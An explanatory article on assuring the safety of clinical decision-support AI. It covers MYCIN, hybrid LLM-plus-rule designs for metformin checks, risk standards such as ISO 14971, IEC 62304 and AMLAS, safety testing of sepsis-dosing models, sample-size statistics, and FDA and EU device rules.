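# Making and judging safe AI for healthcare: where learned models fail and what hybrid designs with explicit medical knowledge add

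## Learned models, rule-based systems and hybrids in medicine

Most artificial intelligence in patient care is clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. It may mark a shadow on a chest X-ray, estimate the risk of sepsis, warn about a drug order or draft an answer to a clinical question. Before a hospital relies on such software, someone has to show that it is safe enough for that use. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the software produces its output.

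A learned model, which some authors call subsymbolic, gets its behaviour from numerical weights that a training procedure fits to data. Neural networks are learned models, including large language models (LLMs), which are very large networks that produce text. In a rule-based system, people write the medical knowledge in a form that both they and the computer can read. They may use if-then rules, an ontology such as SNOMED CT (a formal list of medical concepts and the relations between them), or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between concepts ("drug A interacts with drug B"). The part of a system that holds this knowledge is its symbolic component. A hybrid or neurosymbolic system combines a symbolic component with a learned model.

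The usual argument for hybrids is that learned and symbolic systems have opposite weaknesses. Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, describe deep learning systems as trainable from raw data and robust to errors in it, but with inner workings that are very hard to understand. Symbolic systems use expert knowledge directly and can be inspected, but they are brittle when the data contain errors.

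### One drug order, three ways

Suppose a doctor orders metformin, a common diabetes drug, for a patient with failing kidneys. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, and if it builds up, the patient risks lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is calculated from a blood test and facts such as age and sex. This patient's eGFR is 27 mL/min/1.73 m². According to The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin at all, and doctors should not normally start it in patients between 30 and 45.

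A rule-based system contains rules such as "if the order is metformin and the eGFR is below 30, block the order". If a patient's eGFR is 27, the system blocks the order and displays the rule, so anyone can see why. But the rule works only if the eGFR is in the right field. If the only recent value is in a scanned letter from another clinic, the system does not apply the rule.

A learned model has no such line. Its developers might train it on several hundred thousand past orders, labelled by whether pharmacists cancelled them, and for this patient it might return a 94% probability of cancellation. That figure probably reflects kidney function as well as patterns that nobody wrote down, some medically sensible and others quirks of the hospital that supplied the data. An LLM could take the whole record as input, including the scanned letter, and produce a sentence advising against metformin,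 but nothing in its construction guarantees the same advice for the next patient with the same kidney function.

In one common kind of hybrid, the LLM extracts the drug and the eGFR from the letter, and the rule then checks them. The rule can block the learned model's output and force a new attempt, an abstention or a referral to a person. The weak point is the handoff from the LLM to the rule. If the LLM extracts an eGFR of 72 where the letter has 27, the rule lets the order through for a reason that is easy to read but based on the wrong number.

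Rules also become outdated. In April 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its metformin warnings (FDA, 2016). The labelling had until then relied on blood creatinine alone, and the FDA required manufacturers to recommend eGFR as the better estimate of kidney function. A hospital computer that still held the old rule would have kept applying it without malfunctioning.

### MYCIN and the first medical expert systems

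Rule-based systems came to medicine first, partly because of a setback for neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer network cannot separate classes whose boundary is nonlinear. Interest and funding then declined until the early 1980s, according to *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 history. Researchers turned to expert systems, which combine a knowledge base of rules with an inference engine, the program that applies them.

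The best documented of these is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It grew to about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, explains that the program mainly used backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as finding the likely organism, looked for rules that could establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

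The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows how a user could get MYCIN to explain a question. The patient is a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, and one of MYCIN's questions is whether he acquired the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule behind the question: if the meningitis is bacterial, the smear showed no organisms, the patient has had no neurosurgery and is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (weight 0.75) and for several other bacteria, each with its own weight. The printout also names the rule's author.

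MYCIN could handle failing kidneys too. Bennett and Scott (1980), in *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*, describe a 70 kg patient who needs gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. From his blood creatinine the program estimated a creatinine clearance (CCr, another measure of kidney function) of 42.7, against a lower limit of normal of 80. It then worked out how fast he would eliminate the drug, as a fraction of the normal rate:

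$$Q = \frac{a + b \cdot CCr_{patient}}{a + b \cdot CCr_{normal}}$$

Here *a* is the hourly loss of the drug by routes other than the kidneys, and *b* is the slope relating elimination to clearance. Q came to 0.57. MYCIN offered the doctor a choice between 70 mg every eight hours instead of 119 mg, and the full 119 mg every fourteen hours. It printed the calculation on request. In another consultation, the user had no creatinine value to enter, and MYCIN printed a warning that it could not adjust the dose without one.

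A readable rule can still be wrong. Rule 280 in the same typescript counts as evidence against one fungus as the cause of a meningitis if, among other conditions, the user has entered the patient's race as black, Asian or Indian. It rests on a claim about the susceptibility of "dark-skinned races" to a different fungus. A reviewer today would want to challenge that claim, and can do so because it is written down. Other weaknesses were harder to see. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's last chapter, MYCIN's builders concede that their rule format did not distinguish a chance association at one hospital from a cause or a definition. The weights came from a scheme the builders had devised themselves for handling uncertainty, and a weight of 0.75 did not mean that three in four patients had the organism.

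The program nevertheless performed well. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two more junior doctors and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer. The experts found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

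No ward ever used MYCIN routinely. Its builders, in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, attributed this to "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". Most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult the program, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take half an hour or more on a busy machine. The group had first planned a program to monitor prescriptions using data from the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology computers. A question-and-answer program appealed to them partly because they wouldn't have to link the three.

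MYCIN's rules were hard to keep up to date. Two of the physicians behind the knowledge base were leaving Stanford, and money to extend it was hard to find. Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date. The system also limited what doctors could tell it. Its builders chose backward chaining, in which the program asks for the facts it needs, largely so that it would never have to interpret a doctor's own description of a patient. Doctors therefore could not volunteer a crucial fact and had to wait for the program to ask about it.

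Rule-based systems could still work despite these obstacles, and they did best where medical knowledge was already written down and kept current. The same group later built ONCOCIN for cancer chemotherapy, where written treatment protocols supplied much of the knowledge. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, took five to seven minutes per visit, and went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981.

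### Learned models, language models and the return of hybrids

Stanford's release of EMYCIN, a tool for building similar systems, set off widespread experimentation in universities and companies in the early 1980s, according to Wyatt's commentary on the project's influence. Rule-based systems still could not interpret images. An example in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, a July 2026 white paper by Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, shows why. A rule might hold that an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm on a chest X-ray indicate fluid around the lungs. The rule fits on one line, but it is hard to decide from the pixels whether the diaphragm is obscured. Neural networks learn this kind of task from labelled images, and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took over such work during the 2010s.

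LLMs have since done much the same for free text, which MYCIN's builders deliberately avoided. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) reviews LLMs used for diagnosis, clinical summaries and questions about patient records. It finds that researchers mostly evaluate these models by their scores, often on medical licensing examinations, and that remarkably few studies examine how a model reaches its answer. That gap is a large part of the reason for the renewed interest in hybrids. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues present neurosymbolic methods as a way to put guardrails on LLMs and make them more transparent. They are advocates, with a research grant for neurosymbolic AI in medicine, but they acknowledge that hybrids are more complex to build than learned models or rule-based systems alone, that most existing ones are bespoke and hard to move to another hospital, and that medical knowledge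 graphs are always incomplete.

They also acknowledge that their field has not agreed on what a neurosymbolic system is. In 2022, Hitzler and his colleagues defined it as the combination of neural and symbolic approaches, while granting that the boundaries are not sharp. The 2026 paper, which Hitzler also co-wrote, leaves open whether the learning part has to be a neural network, since some programs learn logical rules directly, and whether the reasoning part has to be logic in the strict sense. It is unclear whether an LLM that only looks up facts in a knowledge graph qualifies. Perhaps an LLM on its own does, since it manipulates words, which are symbols of a sort. Hitzler and his co-authors do not think anyone has precisely defined "symbol" either.

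These labels affect how the evidence should be read. The white paper's list of successes includes an imaging system with a written knowledge base about chest X-rays, which a doctor could read and correct. It contains, for example, instructions for placing a breathing tube. The list also includes a network that predicts a cancer prognosis indicator from microscope slides. Its "knowledge component" is a graph of how regions of the tissue relate to each other in space. The graph contains no medical rule to correct, so the network's results are not evidence about whether explicit medical knowledge prevents errors.

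### Why a learned model is hard to assure

Engineers like to check a component against a specification, a written statement of what it should do for every possible input. For the metformin rule, the specification and the program are nearly identical. The rule's only input is a single number, the eGFR, so a tester can check all of its behavior by trying a few values on either side of 30.

Nobody writes a specification of this kind for a learned model, so no document lists which output belongs to which patient. Developers choose the data, the type of network and the measure of error to reduce. Training then produces a function that exists only as weights, often billions of them. The weights do not contain reasons in a form that a pharmacist could read and dispute. An LLM will give a reason on request, but the same weights generate that reason, and Sim and Chen note that the intermediate steps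 LLMs write out are sometimes wrong.

That leaves testing on cases, and no test can cover every possible patient. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and a real record or X-ray holds far more than twenty findings. A test on a few thousand patients therefore supports a claim about patients in general only if the untested patients resemble the tested ones. The claim weakens when the hospital, the scanner or the mix of patients differs from those in the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues write that no one can verify how deep learning models will perform in new contexts. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, but a hospital can still gather evidence by running a fresh test on its own patients.

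Rule-based systems are only somewhat better off. MYCIN listed 120 organisms, and its builders estimated that there were about a billion possible combinations of six, so they too had to rely on test cases to learn what their rules did together. But an expert could also go through the rules one at a time, find a bad one before it affected a patient, and change it.

### Accuracy, reliability and safety

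Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and it can mislead badly when the dangerous cases are rare. Imagine 1,000 metformin orders, of which 50 are for patients with an eGFR below 30 and the other 950 are acceptable. A checking program flags 45 of the 50 dangerous orders and, wrongly, 95 of the acceptable ones. It is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. Three other measures tell more:

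- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that the program flags: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable orders that it leaves alone: 855 of 950, also 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are right: 45 of 140, or 32%, which means that two alarms in three are false.

A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on these orders and would miss every dangerous one.

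A system is reliable if its performance holds up when the same patient's data are entered twice, when a colleague words the note differently, and when the software moves to another hospital. A reliable system can still be wrong, as the outdated creatinine rule was. Safety depends on which errors remain, how badly they can hurt a patient, and whether anyone catches them in time. It therefore has to be judged for a system in a particular use and cannot be inferred from a model's test score.

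The MYCIN evaluation shows that a more accurate prescriber is not always a safer one. Besides collecting ratings, Yu and colleagues counted the cases in which a prescription failed to cover a treatable organism. The best-rated faculty specialist, with 62.5% of ratings acceptable, had one such case, while the worst-rated, with 42.5%, had none. The doctors who had treated the real patients also had none, partly because they prescribed broadly. In six of the ten cases they gave more antibiotics than the patient needed, which carries its own risks. MYCIN had no such cases either, but ten cases without a miss are very weak evidence about an error that affects one patient in a hundred, since even a program that failed one patient in four would get through ten such cases without a miss about 6% of the time.

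## Turning possible harms into testable safety requirements

Ten meningitis cases were too few to reveal an error that affects one patient in a hundred. To know how many cases would be enough, developers must decide which errors could hurt a patient and how rare each one has to be. Safety engineers have a procedure for making these decisions, much of which comes from older industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and railways.

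### From intended use to safety case

Makers of medical devices follow the procedure as set out in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) has drafted guidance on applying the standard to machine learning.

For the metformin checker described earlier, in which an LLM reads the eGFR from a scanned letter and a rule checks it, the developers start by writing down the intended use and the intended user. Suppose the program checks new metformin orders for adults, and a hospital pharmacist reviews each order afterwards. Without the pharmacist, any dangerous order the program missed would go straight to the patient.

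The developers then list hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard here is that the order screen shows no alert although the patient's eGFR is below 30. This may happen because the LLM misread the number, the letter belongs to someone else, or the value is a year old.

To estimate how likely the hazard is to reach a patient, they follow the chain of events. In the earlier example, 5% of metformin orders were for patients with an eGFR below 30. Suppose that all these values come from letters, that the LLM misreads one such letter in 100 as 30 or more, and that the pharmacist misses one bad order in five. Then

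$$0.05 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.0001$$

so one order in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. Only some of these patients would develop lactic acidosis, but it can kill, so the severity is high.

ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, as *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* points out, so manufacturers have to decide for themselves whether one in 10,000 is acceptable. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest deriving the threshold from the performance of an existing system, from other safety standards, or from the views of experts and users. Under ISO's draft, developers should fix the acceptance criteria for a device before they test it, because the results could otherwise influence the criteria.

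If the risk is too high, the developers add controls. According to *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, ISO 14971 ranks a safer design first, a protective measure second and a warning to the user third. For the metformin checker, the safer design would take the eGFR directly from the laboratory's database. A protective measure would hold the order whenever two separate readings of the letter disagree. The warning would be a line on the screen asking the pharmacist to check the letter, which is the weakest of the three controls but also the cheapest.

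Each control then needs a safety requirement that a tester can check. Such a requirement specifies the cases, the error and the limit, for example: "Of letters that report an eGFR below 30, the LLM shall read no more than 1 in 100 as 30 or above." "The LLM shall read letters accurately" is no use, because no test result could show that the LLM had failed to meet it.

Finally, the developers combine their results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. A claim such as "the risk from missed metformin alerts is controlled" rests on smaller claims about the LLM, the rule and the pharmacist, and each of those rests on a test result or a document. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see which claims lack evidence.

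### Where learned models fit the standards badly

For a learned model, the likelihood of harm is harder to estimate than its severity. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from the wear on its parts, but a learned model gives wrong outputs for certain kinds of patient from its first day in use, and the harm it does depends on how many of those patients the hospital treats. ISO's draft therefore calls for a risk team that includes people who know what the training data mean in clinical practice, as well as specialists in machine learning and software testing. The draft does not apply to devices that use LLMs or other generative AI, so it does not cover the part of the metformin checker that reads the letter.

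A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024) describes the development process. The development team turns user needs into system requirements, and these into software requirements. It divides the software into smaller and smaller items until it reaches units that it does not divide further. Then it checks the units, their integration and the whole system.

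This suits the metformin rule, which is a single small unit. A neural network has no parts with their own medical tasks, so the whole network is one very large unit. Much of what matters also lies outside the code. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) explains that device rules treat a medical learned model as software that other software has largely generated from data. An engineer could review every line of the training program and still miss that the data contained hardly any patients with failing kidneys.

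IEC 62304 also sorts software into safety classes, from A to C, by the harm a failure could cause. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that manufacturers must assume, when assigning a class, that the software will fail. This is a sensible way to decide how much care the development needs, but it doesn't help manufacturers estimate how often a learned model errs or for whom.

A revision is under way, but it will not address much of this problem. According to the scope statement in *Medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, the draft second edition covers AI software but excludes data quality and the validation of an AI system's emergent functions. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and that publication might slip to 2029. Another draft standard, IEC 63450, covers the testing of AI-enabled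 medical devices. The German edition, DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), was open for comment until September 2026.

The University of York's AMLAS method, described in guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, starts from the learned model instead. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake for cars, reports that the full process yields 34 pieces of documentation.

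AMLAS is most useful for turning a clinical requirement into one that a model can meet. For a cancer screening system, Hawkins and colleagues expect some of the model's requirements to be limits on true and false positive rates. Those limits should reflect how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the output. If another component or a person can catch an error, the model's requirement may be looser.

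The method has two gaps that matter in medicine. It covers only the learned component and assumes somebody else has correctly set the requirements for the whole system. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which every training case comes with a right answer, but many treatment decisions, such as how to treat sepsis, have no agreed right answer.

### The AI Clinician and sudden changes of dose

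In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree on the best balance between the two. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of both. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept.

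*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a program trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned which actions lead to the greatest total reward. The program could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 people treated in Boston. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned each block to one of 750 patient states, and suggested a dose of each drug. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

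The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its suggestions had the best survival, according to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. This does not show that the doses saved them, because the sickest patients may have needed unusual doses and died anyway. A reward for survival at 90 days also does not directly penalize dangerous steps during treatment.

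In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) looked for such steps. They adapted another published reinforcement-learning model, a neural network that doses the same two kinds of treatment as the AI Clinician. An intensive care consultant, two safety engineers and two machine-learning engineers went through the planned workflow with a list of prompts: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors, they identified six hazards, including no drug, the wrong drug and a delayed drug.

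The team chose to work on sudden changes between one dose and the next. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make the blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team found 19 possible causes of such changes. Some had nothing to do with AI, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation. Others lay in the model's inputs, reward or training data. One combined the two kinds, with the model recommending a sharp change and the doctor accepting it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

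This analysis led to a requirement for the model: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice." To test it, Jia and colleagues counted the patients who had at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Among 2,160 test patients, the doctors made such a change for 60 (3%), while the model recommended one for 756 (35%).

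The team then retrained the model with two alterations. They gave it the change from the previous dose as an input, and they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = E\left[(Q_{target} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\right] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{thresh},\, 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V_{change}| - 0.75,\, 0)$$

Here *Q* is the network's estimate of the future reward from giving dose *a* to a patient in state *s*, and *θ* stands for the weights. The first term measures the error in that estimate, and the second discourages extreme estimates. In the new third term, *V*<sub>change</sub> is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one. The term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. The developers choose *λ*<sub>2</sub> to set how heavily this term counts.

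After retraining, the number of patients with a sudden change fell from 756 to 170, or 8% of patients. This is a real improvement, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the hazard. But the penalty only discourages sudden changes, whereas a separate rule could block them. Jia and colleagues judged that the model now met the requirement, although its rate was still almost three times the doctors' and they had never specified how close the two rates had to be. They also used the same test patients to find the fault and to judge the repair.

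The threshold also misses some large jumps in dose, which shows that a testable requirement can still allow much of the harm it was meant to prevent. The model chooses among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to the top level counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the top level does not, because the change is only 0.746. The difference between the two jumps would hardly matter to a patient.

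The team claims in its safety case that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis "is controlled". Itworked out the argument for only one hazard, sudden changes in vasopressor dose, and marked the other five vasopressor hazards and everything about fluids as still to be developed. The safety case demonstrates the method well but is not a basis for treating patients.

### Testing the AI Clinician in four hazardous scenarios

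Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Because there was no agreed standard for correct treatment, they looked for treatment that would clearly be wrong. They drew four scenarios of under- or overdosing from clinical experts and the literature, but did not include sudden dose changes. They looked for each scenario in 984,269 decision points from the Boston records.

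| Scenario | Decision points with this patient condition | Doctors took the hazardous action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

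Doctors made at least one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 decision points, and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a value chosen by trial and error. The count fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' total and 6% below the original program's.

Those counts need careful interpretation. Doctors are unlikely to have made a mistake in more than half of all cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, so the doctors may have decided to wait. The data probably also still included some dying patients whose treatment doctors had deliberately limited. A lower count therefore shows that the program fits the experts' definitions better, but not necessarily that patients would be safer. The reported totals also come from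 the training data, so they do not show how the retrained program would do with new patients. Nobody could check whether avoiding the hazardous choices would have improved survival, because no patient had received the program's treatment.

Both models are now outdated as AI systems, but the clinical evidence has advanced more slowly than the technology. Researchers later used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's recommendations affect what doctors prescribe. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still finds that most of the evidence on AI for sepsis fluids is retrospective. It concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage and that stronger evidence is needed before any system works unsupervised.

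### How many cases a failure rate requires

Suppose that a requirement does state a number, and the system passes every test. How low a failure rate has the developer shown? If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

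A developer who tests 300 cases without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs in *n* cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim needs about 47,000 cases. If Jia and colleagues' model had made no sudden changes for their 2,160 test patients, they could have claimed a rate below about 1 in 720.

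Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards *n*. An LLM cannot miss a dangerously low eGFR in a letter that reports a normal one. If 5% of metformin orders involve an eGFR below 30, a developer has to collect about 600,000 orders to get 30,000 that count. The third scenario in Festor and colleagues' study arose at only 661 of almost a million decision points. Even with no failures at those 661 points, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 220.

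The cases must also be independent, and medical records seldom are. A patient who stays in intensive care for days contributes many four-hour blocks, and a model that misjudges the patient in one block will probably do so in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{effective} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of blocks per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in blocks from the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 blocks, 20 from each of 1,500 patients, are equivalent to only about 2,900 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 950. Errors are also correlated between patients who share a hospital, a laboratory or a scanner. Festor and colleagues treated every decision as independent in their significance tests, which probably made their results look more certain than they were.

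More data from the same source would not make the cases representative, because the Boston database covers only six intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Hawkins and colleagues describe COVID-19 models for predicting deaths in intensive care that were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which shifted with the number of free beds. Researchers also clean their data before testing. Jia and colleagues had good reasons to leave out patients with undocumented fluid intake or erroneous fluid records, but a working system would have to handle such patients every day.

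Developers can reduce the burden by testing each step separately. The metformin estimate of one dangerous order in 10,000 was based partly on the LLM misreading one letter in 100 and the pharmacist missing one bad order in five. To show that its error rate is that low, the LLM would have to read about 300 letters reporting a low eGFR, all correctly. A modest study could measure the pharmacist's rate. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the pharmacist is no more likely to miss an order when the LLM has misread the letter. Both could misread a smudged scan, and a pharmacist who has come to trust the program may not open the letter.

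## What regulators require, including explanations

A developer who has written safety requirements and estimated failure rates must also satisfy the law before selling the software. The evidence the developer must give the regulator and the information it must give users depend on whether the software counts as a medical device and, if so, how risky it is.

### When decision support is a medical device

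In the United States, software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

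1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

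A program that looks for shadows on a chest X-ray fails the first criterion, but a warning about metformin can meet all four. An eGFR is a single laboratory result, which FDA counts as medical information, and the agency lists alerts about drug interactions and contraindications among its examples of exempt software. FDA does not exempt software that is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment, so a metformin checker that blocked the order without letting the pharmacist override it might well fail the third criterion.

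The European Union has no comparable exemption. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled, in *Snitem and Philips France*, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The same metformin warning could therefore fall outside FDA's device rules but still need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, before a hospital in France could buy it.

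### The fourth criterion as a demand for explanation

The fourth criterion is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation. To meet it, FDA recommends that the maker state the intended user and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts for each patient and flag missing or unexpected values. Makers may use other methods if a professional can still review the basis for the software's recommendation.

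FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. In one, an exempt program lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the practice guideline they are based on, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected input was missing.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, lists another program that fails the fourth criterion. The program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs and gives too little detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients. The doctor also cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

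The mammogram program that failed the criteria is legal, but it is a device, so its maker must meet FDA's requirements for devices. The fourth criterion lets makers choose between showing clinicians the basis for each recommendation and accepting FDA oversight. A maker with an opaque model can accept oversight.

LLMs can qualify for the exemption too. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA's transcript of a public meeting in March, an official said that LLM-based software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. That doesn't settle what happens when an LLM cites a real guideline but gives a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced the recommendation. A doctor could check the advice against the guideline, which may be enough for the exemption, but would not learn why the model gave it. FDA may ask for usability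 testing when it doubts that users can review the basis for a recommendation, but the official said the agency had no specific recommendations on how to design the tests.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The four criteria come from the statute and did not change. The most important revision concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list.

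Such software still fails the third criterion, because FDA treats a specific output as more than support for a decision. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software legally remains a device, and FDA could change its policy without a new act of Congress. A hospital cannot infer from the lack of enforcement that FDA has reviewed the product.

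The same policy covers a single risk score, such as one for a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, where one score is clinically appropriate. It also covers a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The antibiotic example is odd because more than one antibiotic is often reasonable, as the experts' disagreements in the MYCIN evaluation suggest. FDA gives examples of when one option is appropriate but does not provide a test that a maker could apply to a new case.

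FDA also stopped treating time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion. The National Law Review pointed out at least one remaining reference to the old position in the 6 January text, and the corrected version removed it. FDA still considers time pressure and automation bias under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional who must act at once has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to accept it.

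Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so most software for urgent uses is still a device. FDA's examples include a program that raises an alarm for sepsis and one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, although the official at the March meeting added that not every 24-hour prediction fails the criteria. The sepsis dosing models that Jia, Festor and their colleagues tested would almost certainly be devices, since they recommend specific doses to doctors treating unstable patients.

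### Risk classes and the evidence they bring

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. If no similar product exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. A 510(k) often contains no prospective clinical trial, so FDA clearance does not mean that anyone has shown a benefit to patients.

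The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software mainly by the harm that a wrong decision based on it could cause. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if the decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess devices, must review products in all three classes. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date.

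For the metformin checker, the risk of death from lactic acidosis points towards a high risk class. The pharmacist's review lowers the chance of harm, but Rule 11 refers to the impact a decision may have, without specifying how likely that impact must be. Careful people could disagree about the class, so a maker would want the notified body's view early.

### FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI

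Neither system was designed for software that can produce a different sentence each time it runs. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also does not address whether FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

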